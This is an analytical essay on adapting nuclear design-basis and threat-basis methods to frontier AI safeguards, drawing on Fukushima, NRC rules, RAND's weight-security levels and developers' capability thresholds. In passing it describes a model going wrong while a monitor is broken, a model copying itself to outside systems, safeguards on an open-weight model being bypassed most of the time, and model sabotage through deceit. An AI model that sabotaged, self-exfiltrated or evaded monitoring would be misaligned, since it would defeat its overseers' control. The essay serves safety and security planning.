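# Whether design-basis reasoning can transfer to safeguards for advanced AI

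## What is a design basis, and why do some engineers propose one for AI?

A design basis is the set of events, conditions or attackers that a system must withstand. Engineers use design bases for dams, levees and buildings as well as for nuclear reactors, for which regulators have written the most detailed rules. Before construction starts, a reactor's designers decide how high a flood, how strong an earthquake and how large a pipe break the plant must survive, and they size the walls, pumps and emergency generators to match. Each accident or natural event they specify is a design basis event. Anything worse is an exceedance, and engineers plan for it separately, usually to a looser standard.

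Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical software, suggested carrying the method over to advanced AI in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). It would apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, and to their safeguards. Safeguards include misuse filters, access limits, monitoring, protection against theft, and any other measure that keeps a model from causing serious harm. The counterpart of the design flood would be a design envelope, the stated limits of model capability, attacker strength and conditions of use within which a developer claims that a safeguard works. Whether this is a good idea depends on the many conditions the method needs in order to work for reactors.

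### How engineers set a design basis

The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a design basis as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, according to established criteria, so that a facility can withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. The American legal definition, reproduced in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000) by NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade body, is more numerical. It covers the functions that a component must perform and the values chosen as "reference bounds for design". People choose these values, and the rest of the method is largely a discipline for choosing them defensibly.

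The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), the British regulator's guide for its inspectors, describes the sequence, which starts with the operator listing every fault that could begin a chain of events leading to a significant radiation dose. "Significant" means as little as 0.1 millisieverts to a worker or 0.01 to someone outside the site. Engineers build the list by walking the plant, asking how each component could fail and how each process could deviate from what was intended, and reading the accident history of similar plants. The list has to cover shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, because maintenance crews open barriers that are otherwise closed. Designers and regulators have compiled standard lists for power reactors over many decades, but the regulator tells its inspectors to ask why a standard list suits the particular design.

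A list like that is far too long to design against item by item, so engineers group similar faults and choose one severe case, called the bounding event, to represent each group. In the American rules, for example, the bounding loss-of-coolant accident is a break equivalent to completely severing the largest pipe in the cooling system. Engineers reason that if the emergency cooling can cope with that break, it can cope with a smaller leak.

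The safety margin is the distance between the worst condition engineers expect and the condition at which the safeguard would fail. If the worst flood they expect is 5 metres and the pumps would fail at 7, the margin is 2 metres. The margin allows for errors in the estimate, and much of it comes from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Analysts assume that the exposed person stands where the dose is highest, that the plant is in the least favourable state its operating rules permit, and that the worst permitted combination of equipment is out for repair.

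Once the event and the assumptions are fixed, the operator has to show that the plant survives. This analysis is deterministic, meaning that analysts assume the event happens, however unlikely it is. They also assume that one component of the safety equipment fails at the same time, and they don't count on lower-grade equipment that might have helped. If the calculated dose stays within the limits, the plant passes.

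Events outside the chosen set are beyond the design basis. Engineers still study them, and regulators paid them much closer attention after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but the standard of proof is different. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects operators to study these events with severe accident analysis and with probabilistic analysis, which adds up the likelihood of many different failures, but it does not require conservative assumptions throughout. Operators must also revisit the whole exercise at periodic reviews, because plants age, people modify them, and new evidence about hazards emerges.

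### By frequency or by judgement

There are two ways of deciding how bad the bounding event should be. One is to fix a frequency and ask what event corresponds to it. British practice does this, with different cut-offs for different sources of trouble:

| Source of the event | Operators may leave it out of the design basis if it is rarer than |
|---|---|
| Natural hazards, such as earthquakes and floods | 1 in 10,000 years |
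| Man-made external hazards, and internal hazards such as fire | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Faults in the plant itself | about 1 in 100,000 years |

The rule for earthquakes is ten times laxer than the rule for fires because, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the data do not exist to work out rarer natural events. The limit for natural hazards is therefore set where the evidence runs out, which is not necessarily where the danger becomes tolerable. The regulator also insists on the "about" in the last row, because nobody can measure a frequency near 1 in 100,000 years with any precision. Inspectors are also supposed to look for cliff edges, cases where an event only slightly worse than the chosen one would cause sudden disaster.

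Frequency also determines how many separate defences a plant needs. For high-hazard sites, the regulator typically wants operators to analyse any chain of failures likelier than about 1 in 10 million per year. It will not accept that a set of duplicate safety devices fails less often than once in 100,000 demands, since a single common cause can disable all the copies together. If a fault happens once in 100 years and the devices fail once in 100,000 demands, the chain's frequency is 1 in 10 million per year, exactly at the threshold. With a more believable failure rate of 1 in 10,000, its frequency is ten times the threshold. The plant therefore needs a second defence that works on a different principle, whereas a fault that happens once in 10,000 years needs only one good set of equipment.

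The other way is to judge what the worst credible case would be, without assigning it a frequency. The severed pipe is an easy example, because a pipe cannot break more than completely. Natural hazards have no such upper limit, so the choice depends entirely on what engineers judge to be credible. Judgement can also exclude an event. British operators may leave out the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel, against which no practicable protection exists, if they can make a special argument, held to a demanding standard, that it will not happen.

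In practice regulators mix the two. The American rules require designers to assume the severed pipe, but let them disregard some of its effects, such as the whipping of the broken ends, where approved analyses show that a rupture is extremely improbable. The terms are also not quite settled. In 2026 the American regulator, the NRC, proposed adding definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to its regulations, under a heading that includes the phrase "determinate and data-backed thresholds".

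### What a constant probability implies

Choosing by frequency assumes that the hazard is stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time, so past frequency is a guide to future frequency. Engineers seldom need to state this assumption. The geology that produces earthquakes off a given coast hardly changes over the life of a power station, so engineers can learn something about the next forty years from a record of the last thousand.

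Given a stationary hazard, the risk over a plant's lifetime follows from one line of algebra. Let *p* be the probability of an exceedance in any one year. The chance of getting through a year without one is 1 − *p*. If the years are independent of each other, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the probability of at least one exceedance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a plant that runs for 40 years, this gives:

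| Size of event | Annual probability *p* | Chance of at least one exceedance in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1-in-100-year | 0.01 | 33% |
| 1-in-1,000-year | 0.001 | 3.9% |
| 1-in-10,000-year | 0.0001 | 0.4% |

The first row shows why a reactor should be built to withstand more than the 100-year flood. The last row is reassuring for a single plant, but less so for an industry. If 100 plants are each designed for a 1-in-10,000-year event, and the hazards at each site are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one plant will face an event worse than it was designed for within 40 years.

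By the same formula, engineers would need a record of about 30,000 years without an exceedance to be 95% confident that a site's annual probability is below 1 in 10,000. Forty years without one are compatible, at the same confidence level, with an annual probability as high as 7%. Since no one has 30,000 years of tide-gauge readings, engineers extrapolate from smaller events and look for physical traces of older ones, in sediments for example. Both techniques assume the hazard is stationary. If *p* drifts, a long record is no longer an advantage, because the older part of it describes a different hazard.

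### The design tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

A design basis can be badly wrong even when the hazard is about as stationary as natural hazards get. Acton and Hibbs (2012) traced how this happened at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

The plant's licensing documents gave a design tsunami of 3.1 metres above mean sea level. That was the height of a single wave, which an earthquake off Chile had sent to the Fukushima coast in 1960. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), therefore put the seawater intake buildings at 4 metres and the main buildings on a slope at 10 metres. In 2002 Japan's civil engineers published a new method for assessing tsunamis, and TEPCO voluntarily raised its design tsunami to 5.7 metres, which was higher than the seawater pumps. The regulator neither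 reviewed the analysis nor updated the licence.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, cut all six power lines from the grid to the plant. The emergency diesel generators started, but about 45 minutes later the tsunami arrived. TEPCO and the civil engineers' society later estimated its height just before landfall at 13.1 metres, more than twice the revised design basis. As it ran up the slope, the water reached 14 to 15 metres in many places and over 17 in a few. The tsunami destroyed the seawater pumps, and eleven of the twelve generators in service failed. Over the next three days the three reactors that had been running lost cooling one after another, and their fuel melted.

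Before the accident, there was already evidence that a larger wave was possible. In the preceding decade or so, Japanese researchers had found sediment layers suggesting that massive tsunamis struck the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869 AD. One catalogue of tsunamis in and around Japan listed twelve since 1498 with a maximum height above 10 metres. In 2008, TEPCO's own preliminary simulations of a repeat of the 869 earthquake indicated that the company had seriously underestimated the hazard. TEPCO doubted the results and planned to investigate further, but it seems not to have done so. It told the regulator about the results on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

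If such a tsunami occurs once per thousand years on average, the chance of one over 40 years is 3.9%, about ten times what a 1-in-10,000-year standard would allow. The first reactor at the site began operating in March 1971, almost exactly 40 years before the accident.

Acton and Hibbs concluded that the accident was preventable. They wrote that TEPCO and the regulator "might" have foreseen a wave on this scale if they had followed international practice, and they chose that word over "would" because warning signs are much easier to spot afterwards. Seismologists had expected an earthquake of only about magnitude 7.5 in the area. Acton and Hibbs were more confident that generators on higher ground, watertight rooms for the emergency power supplies and better shielding for the pumps could have prevented a major accident, whether or not anyone had predicted the wave's height correctly.

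The second claim seems to fit well with what happened at the Tokai-2 plant, a hundred miles south of Fukushima. The owner was partway through walling off and sealing two pits that housed seawater pumps when the tsunami hit. Water entered one pit through unsealed pipe openings and disabled the cooling for one generator. The sealed pit stayed dry, which saved the other two generators. Acton and Hibbs judged that without this work, the plant would almost certainly have lost all three. Floods or earthquakes also exceeded what plants were designed for in France in 1999, India in 2004, elsewhere in Japan in 2007 and Virginia in 2011, and operators shut the reactors down safely each time.

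### Margin for a short record, and its limits

American rules had long addressed the danger of relying on a short historical record. The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which grew out of a 1967 proposal, required designers to start with the most severe natural event reported for the site and its surroundings, then add "sufficient margin for the limited accuracy, quantity, and period of time" of the historical data. The criteria still contained this requirement in August 2026. A newer section of the American rules, *External hazards*, dates from March 2026 and similarly requires the frequencies and sizes of hazards to reflect uncertainty in the data, models and methods.

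It is sensible to require a larger margin when the record is shorter, but the criterion includes no formula for how large is sufficient. A designer who has seen one 3-metre wave has no obvious way to tell whether the right allowance is 2 metres or 10.

The legal scholar Daniel Farber thought the trouble went deeper. In Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the “Design-Basis Event”*, written a year after the accident, he called design-basis planning "a crude tool". Drawing partly on the report of the task force that the NRC had set up after Fukushima, he argued that the choice of event can be arbitrary. The planner of the New Orleans flood defences, for example, left some historic hurricanes out of the calculations on the theory that they were outliers. He also objected that the method gives people little reason to prepare for anything past the line they have drawn. And the public tends to misread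 the line as a promise. Communities build up behind levees designed for the 100-year storm in the belief that they are safe for a century, when the standard means a 1% chance of flooding every year. (Over a full century, by the formula above, that comes to 63%.)

Farber allowed that the method may be adequate in some settings. For large projects that could fail catastrophically, he wanted more probabilistic analysis and more defence in depth, which means several safeguards arranged so that one still holds when another fails. British guidance already calls for both alongside the design basis, so much of his criticism applies only to a design basis used alone. The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, because probabilistic analysis draws on the same records and an analyst can still leave out inconvenient hurricanes.

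### The proposal for AI

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose background is in the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls, described themselves as outsiders to AI. They presented their paper in November 2024 at a conference in Berkeley held by the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

They began by dividing the traditional safety engineering process into eight steps, from describing the system's environment, through analysing hazards and checking that the safety requirements cover them, to building the system, verifying it and making the overall safety case. They reported that verification has not caused any accident in modern aviation, because software and hardware do what the specification demands. The failures come from the earlier work of deciding what the system has to cope with. They cited two fatal Boeing 737 crashes in which the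 designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in one sensor.

The earlier work is even harder for a frontier model. An autopilot is installed in a known aircraft with a trained crew, whereas developers of general-purpose models never see many of the products that use them, and untrained people use the models for purposes nobody planned. The usual response has been to write scenarios, such as ones about biological weapons or the undermining of democracy. Bloomfield and Rushby accepted scenarios as illustrations but pointed out that a handful of them does not cover an infinite set of possibilities. They made a similar complaint about the safety commitments that AI companies had signed in Seoul earlier in 2024, which appeared to address worst cases but included no explanation of how those cases had been selected.

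Some engineers therefore propose a design basis for AI. Developers would define "justified worst-case events that bound the space", as reactor designers do with the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that might crash into the reactor building, or they would work with a distribution of such events. For security, the equivalent is a design basis threat, a specified attacker whom the defences must defeat. The paper did not work out an example for AI. In a hypothetical case, a developer might take the longest unsupervised run that a model will make with access to live computer systems, assume that the model goes wrong at the worst moment and that one of the monitors is broken, and then have to show that the remaining safeguards contain the damage.

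This kind of engineering is attractive partly because it does not require anyone to understand the inner workings of the dangerous component. A reactor's protection system monitors a few outward quantities, such as temperature, pressure, coolant flow and nuclear activity, and intervenes when they leave a safe range, without needing a detailed picture of the core. Bloomfield and Rushby recommended the same arrangement for AI, with simple, thoroughly checked "guards" around a model whose workings remain obscure. This suits the current state of the technology better than requiring a full account of what happens inside a trained model. But it assumes that someone can identify the outward quantities that reveal trouble, as engineers can for reactors by using physics.

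The evidence that the system survives would also be weaker. Engineers certify critical aircraft functions to failure rates of around one in a billion per hour, based on a detailed understanding of how the parts work. According to the paper, the methods available for learned models are black-box ones such as random testing and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and these "deliver very low confidence". A developer could state an envelope precisely and still have only weak evidence that the safeguards hold inside it.

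They also asked for representative everyday uses to go through the full safety process, so that worst cases would not crowd out everything else. Small harms can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale, and a list of catastrophes would miss them. Anyone who adopts a design basis for AI from this paper should probably include everyday uses too.

Their most serious reservation was that events can vary along many dimensions, and that for AI "it may be difficult to enumerate a set with adequate coverage". They mentioned this only briefly, but listing events is the first step of the method, and other work on AI safety supports the concern. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats nuclear defence in depth as a useful source of principles but a poor model to copy directly, partly because reactors and their accidents follow a limited number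 of patterns, while AI systems have many possible designs and ways to fail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the structured safety arguments that engineers call safety cases, found it still unclear which hazardous events a developer of frontier AI should identify. The reactor industry could draw its lists from decades of operating experience with machines that resemble one another.

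Time might fix the list, but not necessarily a second difficulty. Bounding only works where events can be ranked by severity. A wall that stops a 10-metre wave also stops a 5-metre wave. Even for tsunamis the ranking is imperfect. Acton and Hibbs faulted the Japanese method of 2002 for covering only how high the water would rise and neglecting its force and the debris it carries. For AI misuse, it is much less clear what the scale would be. A filter that blocks an elaborate attempt to extract dangerous instructions may let through a plain request in an unusual language, so a developer who had tested only the elaborate attempt would have little assurance about other attempts.

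## Which attackers are AI safeguards built to withstand?

Attackers are easier to rank than misuse attempts. Twenty armed attackers with inside help are a greater threat than two people without it, and nuclear regulators have relied on comparisons like this since the 1970s. They specify the attackers' numbers, skills, tools and inside help in a design basis threat. AI developers and governments have begun to write similar descriptions, mostly of people who might try to steal a model.

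### The attacker at a nuclear plant

The American version is a regulation, 10 CFR 73.1 (eCFR, *Purpose and scope*). It describes two threats, sabotage that would release radiation and theft of weapons-usable material. In both, the attackers have military training, know which equipment to target and are willing to kill or be killed. They carry explosives and silenced automatic weapons, and may come by land or water, in one group or several. An insider may let them in, disable the alarms or join the fighting. The plant must also withstand an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack.

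The regulation doesn't specify the number of attackers or the size of a bomb. The NRC keeps those details in separate documents that are classified or otherwise restricted. It can update these documents after its periodic threat reviews without amending the regulation, as long as the changes stay within the regulation's wording.

GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit for Congress, describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the attacker that nuclear plants must be able to withstand. NRC staff trained in threat assessment follow intelligence about terrorists worldwide, use a screening tool to evaluate particular abilities, and recommend changes in the definition to the agency's commissioners. They don't derive the attacker from an annual probability, as engineers do with a flood.

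To set the size of the attacking force after 11 September 2001, NRC staff studied group sizes in hundreds of past terrorist attacks, including the rare large ones, along with the few known attacks on guarded facilities and the terrorists' own training manuals. These statistics describe how many people take part when an attack happens, not the chance of an attack next year. They also depend on how the analyst counts attacks. Some members of the public wanted plants to be able to repel at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September. The NRC replied that one official report had described four separate hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The first count gives a force of about five, and the second gives 19.

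The commissioners then limit the threat to the largest adversary against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend, according to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007). This limit has little to do with what terrorists can do. The agency did not intend this threat as a worst case, because there is no theoretical limit to the attacks that people can imagine. It left out attack by aircraft on the grounds that stopping one takes military weapons. About 820 of the 919 public comments asked for steel barriers or similar protection against aircraft, but the NRC refused and relied instead on measures to limit the damage after a crash.

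GAO found the process generally logical but objected to its final steps. After the nuclear industry complained that some weapons were too expensive to defend against, or belonged to an enemy state, the staff dropped certain weapons from their recommendations. The commissioners then removed two more that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use, without giving explicit criteria for what was reasonable. NRC officials answered that the staff's changes came from further analysis of the intelligence, and that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. That may be so, but without criteria an outsider can't tell whether a weapon was left out because terrorists are unlikely to have it or because the guards couldn't defend against it.

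The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13) does not require a nuclear plant's owner to provide design features or other measures specifically against attacks by an enemy of the country. The rule dates from 1967, when there was concern that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. Its main purpose was to make clear that private owners were not responsible for fighting off foreign armed forces. The new American rules for advanced reactors contain the same exclusion, which is reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts*.

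The 1967 rule relieves the owner of responsibility without naming the agency that takes over, and the NRC cannot order troops to a plant. When commenters asked for a clear boundary between the owner's job and the government's, the NRC answered that such a boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and that guards, police and federal agencies should plan together. It also insisted that "beyond the design basis threat" and "enemy of the state" are different categories, and did not use the 1967 rule to excuse plants from defending against al-Qaeda, for example.

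Design basis threats have been in the regulations since 1979, according to the NRC. The agency reviews the threat twice a year, but by 2006 it had revised it only twice. It added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear site the same year. In April 2003, nineteen months after 11 September, it ordered plants to prepare for a larger force with better weapons by the end of October 2004. Interim orders had tightened security sooner, but the deadline came about three years after the attack that showed the old threat was too small. A year after the deadline, the NRC had tested 20 of the 65 sites with mock attacks. The industry put the cost of its security improvements since 2001 at more than $1.2 billion.

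Specifying the attacker does not by itself determine the level of protection. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed keeping the design basis threat but loosening the requirements around it. Plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders, and with the agency's approval they could rely entirely on police or other off-site armed responders. They could aim to keep any radiation release below a set dose instead of preventing significant damage to the reactor core, as the present rule requires. "Reasonable assurance" would replace "high assurance", although the commissioners decided in 2016 that the two terms meant the same thing.

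NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the agency's announcement (NRC, 2026) that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". Edwin Lyman, a physicist and long-standing critic of the agency, replied in UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the new aim would tolerate releases worse than those from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final rule for 23 November 2026. Both sides could agree on which attacker to plan for and still disagree about what the guards have to achieve, so a threat statement for AI would also need to define a successful defence.

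### RAND's five classes

The AI asset most like nuclear material is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, sorts the people who might try to steal weights into five classes and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each should stop.

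| Class of attacker | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1 capable person | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunists | 1 capable person with some tools ready | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
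| Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public expertise | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The institutions in the last two rows are mainly state intelligence agencies. They also have advantages that money cannot quickly buy, such as the access to communications networks they have gained over decades. In RAND's wording, security at the first four levels should be likely to thwart the matching attacker, but at SL5, which covers the strongest attackers, a developer need only be able to claim plausibly that it would.

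These figures are public, unlike the NRC's, so outsiders can argue about them. They are only a scale, and become a design basis threat when someone decides which class of attacker a particular model must be safe from.

Insiders fit the scale badly. RAND grouped them with crime syndicates, but a single employee with the right access may do in an afternoon, at no expense, what ten outside professionals could not do in months. The NRC avoids this problem by assuming that an attacking force of any size might have inside help.

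### Designing for the strongest attacker

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes RAND's top class of attackers as given and sets out what might stop them. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on about 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from the leading AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The standard is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating AI research, because a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage its models.

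Under the draft, the company trains and runs its models on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay in enclaves inside that network. Each enclave is in a single building, and its computers run only code that the company has tested and signed. The link out of an enclave has a physical limit on its capacity. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and the link carried 1 megabit per second, copying them out would take about six months, even for an attacker who controlled every computer inside. Transfers too large for the link have to travel on encrypted disks.

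Unlike most software defences, a physical limit works equally well however skilled the attacker is. But it doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, and research secrets may be small enough to fit through the link. The draft therefore adds vetting, shielded rooms, a rule that sensitive work needs two people present, and chips that keep the weights encrypted until they are used.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledged several problems they could not solve. They did not know whether companies can ever vet staff well enough on their own or need the government's help. They judged the best available methods for detecting maliciously altered training data insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They were also unsure whether any encrypted long-distance link can withstand attack by a state. If none can, training one model across several sites may become infeasible. Commercial chips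 are also inadequate, partly because their makers do not design them to resist physical attack, and new security features take years to develop. The draft treats a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider, but includes no measures specific to that case.

The NRC limits its attacker to one that private guards can defeat, so it can require every plant to defeat that attacker, and stronger attackers are someone else's responsibility. The SL5 group started with the strongest attacker and left open whether a private company can defeat it at all. The group is more honest about the danger, but for now a company could comply fully with the draft and still not know whether it was safe from the attacker named in it.

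### Attackers that developers leave out

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their security should stop. The goal must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must take account of the model's current and expected abilities. This is close to a design basis threat, except that the developer specifies the attackers instead of a regulator. The code does not name hostile states, but a developer that expects an attack from one must include it.

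Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the equipment they run on. That requirement has applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce it. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that its security is adequate.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further than the code requires and published a list of attackers that its security did not have to stop. The list was part of ASL-3, a package of safeguards for models above a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company thought stronger protection necessary. Under the March 2025 version of the policy, ASL-3 security had to withstand criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use known techniques against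 many targets at once. It did not have to withstand state programmes that singled out Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with state-level backing that could build new kinds of attack from flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic excluded these groups because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not add meaningfully to their ability to do harm.

In May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy widened the exclusion to cover sophisticated insiders as well as state-compromised ones. Eight days after that version took effect, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

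The original reasoning works best for a state that already has a biological weapons programme and would learn little from the model. It is less convincing for insiders, because an employee who takes the weights can sell or publish them, possibly to the benefit of the criminals and terrorists the standard was meant to keep out. The same could happen if a state stole the weights and guarded them poorly. A nuclear plant's design basis threat has no such exemption and includes knowledgeable insiders who take an active part, regardless of who sponsors them.

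The comparison with the 1967 nuclear rule also fails in one important respect, because the United States has armed forces to fight the foreign armies that the NRC excuses plants from fighting. A foreign agency that breaks into a company's network may never encounter such a force. Thiergart and colleagues thought that companies might need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers just to vet their staff properly. If a developer's threat statement excludes hostile states and no government has agreed to take them on, no one is responsible for stopping their attacks.

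### Why a threat statement needs a date

Describing an attacker by number of people and budget assumes that a given amount of money buys a given amount of skill, and AI is changing how much it buys. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build by itself sophisticated, complete exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system). Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

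Five months later, attackers could download a similar model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined a model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released with open weights, so anyone could run and modify it. They found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They published the analysis through Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but testers elsewhere have also found a short gap between closed and open models.

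In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the group's index of cyber ability, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it trailed by four to seven months. The institute's figure for models released in the first nine months of 2025 was six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had similar cyber abilities to a closed model from February.

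These figures come from different tests and do not show a clear trend. The lower end of the British range comes from 70 short tasks, and the upper end comes from long simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI regarded the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and its simulated networks had no defenders. But it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the big jump that closed models had made in April, though GLM-5.3 suggests that they can do so quickly.

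A hypothetical company writes in January 2026 that its security will stop a criminal group of ten professionals with $1 million, assuming that such a group cannot build complete exploits without scarce experts. By April a closed model can build them, and by September so can a model that the criminals can download. The group still has ten people and $1 million, but it is now more capable than the attacker the company designed for. The company therefore has to date its statement and specify which AI tools it assumes the attackers have.

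Anthropic's exclusion of about ten non-state groups has the same weakness. It rested on a 2025 judgement that very few groups outside governments could build novel attacks. These attacks take more than building an exploit, so GLM-5.3 does not enable every criminal to carry them out, but that count is probably out of date. A group that gains the skill from a downloaded model may also be one that stolen weights would make much more dangerous, which was the reason for keeping weaker groups in scope.

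The cost of attacks has also changed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from late October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 built working one-click exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. That is the entire budget of an amateur on RAND's scale. An amateur would still have to get someone at an AI company to click, move from that person's browser to the servers holding the weights, and copy the weights out unnoticed. But RAND's scale separates amateurs from professionals partly by budget, so it needs revision when a working browser exploit costs $1,000.

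Nuclear plants' assumptions about attackers have also become outdated, but more slowly. Attackers acquired vehicle bombs and coordinated teams over decades, so a three-year response was tolerable because it was finished before the next change. The NRC keeps a general regulation and updates the details separately. This approach might suit AI, since a company could revise its assumptions about attackers' tools without rewriting its whole policy, but rebuilding the defences takes much longer than updating a document. AISI described the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. If a company waited until a closed model demonstrated a new ability and then took six months to raise its security, it would finish at about the time attackers were downloading an equivalent open model.

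## Can safeguards be set against a stated level of AI capability?

How strong a safeguard needs to be depends on the model as well as the attacker. A filter adequate for a model that can explain a chemistry textbook may be far too weak for one that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Since 2023 the leading developers have tied their safeguards to capability thresholds, and Anthropic has published a log of changes to its policy for doing this. That policy is probably the longest trial so far of anything like a design basis for AI.

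### From a named danger to a stronger safeguard

A developer begins by naming an ability that would make a catastrophe much more likely. One example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

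The developer then tests for that ability. It can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so it uses substitutes, such as questions about each stage of weapon-making, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and occasionally laboratory studies. Testers have to draw the ability out carefully, because careless questioning makes a model look weaker than it is. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best software tools available. The company still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

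The test also needs a safety margin, so that it triggers before the model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, measured this margin in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from a third of the computation, effective compute triples for the same amount of computation. Under the policy, a test should trigger when the model is still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the threshold. Anthropic also agreed to retest after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training run.

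Suppose a model is a little more than a sixfold increase away from the threshold, so the test does not quite trigger. If the next test comes after a fourfold increase, the model will then be only about a 1.5-fold increase from the threshold. The developer must have stronger safeguards working before the model reaches it, or stop.

Capability thresholds have an advantage over design floods because a developer can choose not to train or release its next model, whereas a dam's owner cannot control how much it rains. Anthropic, for example, paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In principle, a developer could keep all its models within the capability level its safeguards were designed for, but it cannot control its competitors' models.

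### Where developers draw the line

OpenAI sets two levels of capability threshold, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical model opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and safeguards during development for a Critical one. Anthropic's current policy has a single list of thresholds.

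| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | High: gives such people meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Replaces the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
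| Cyber attack | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this unaided for unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on them |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
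| Sabotage by the model itself | Has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deceit to make serious sabotage plausible | Under study, with no threshold |

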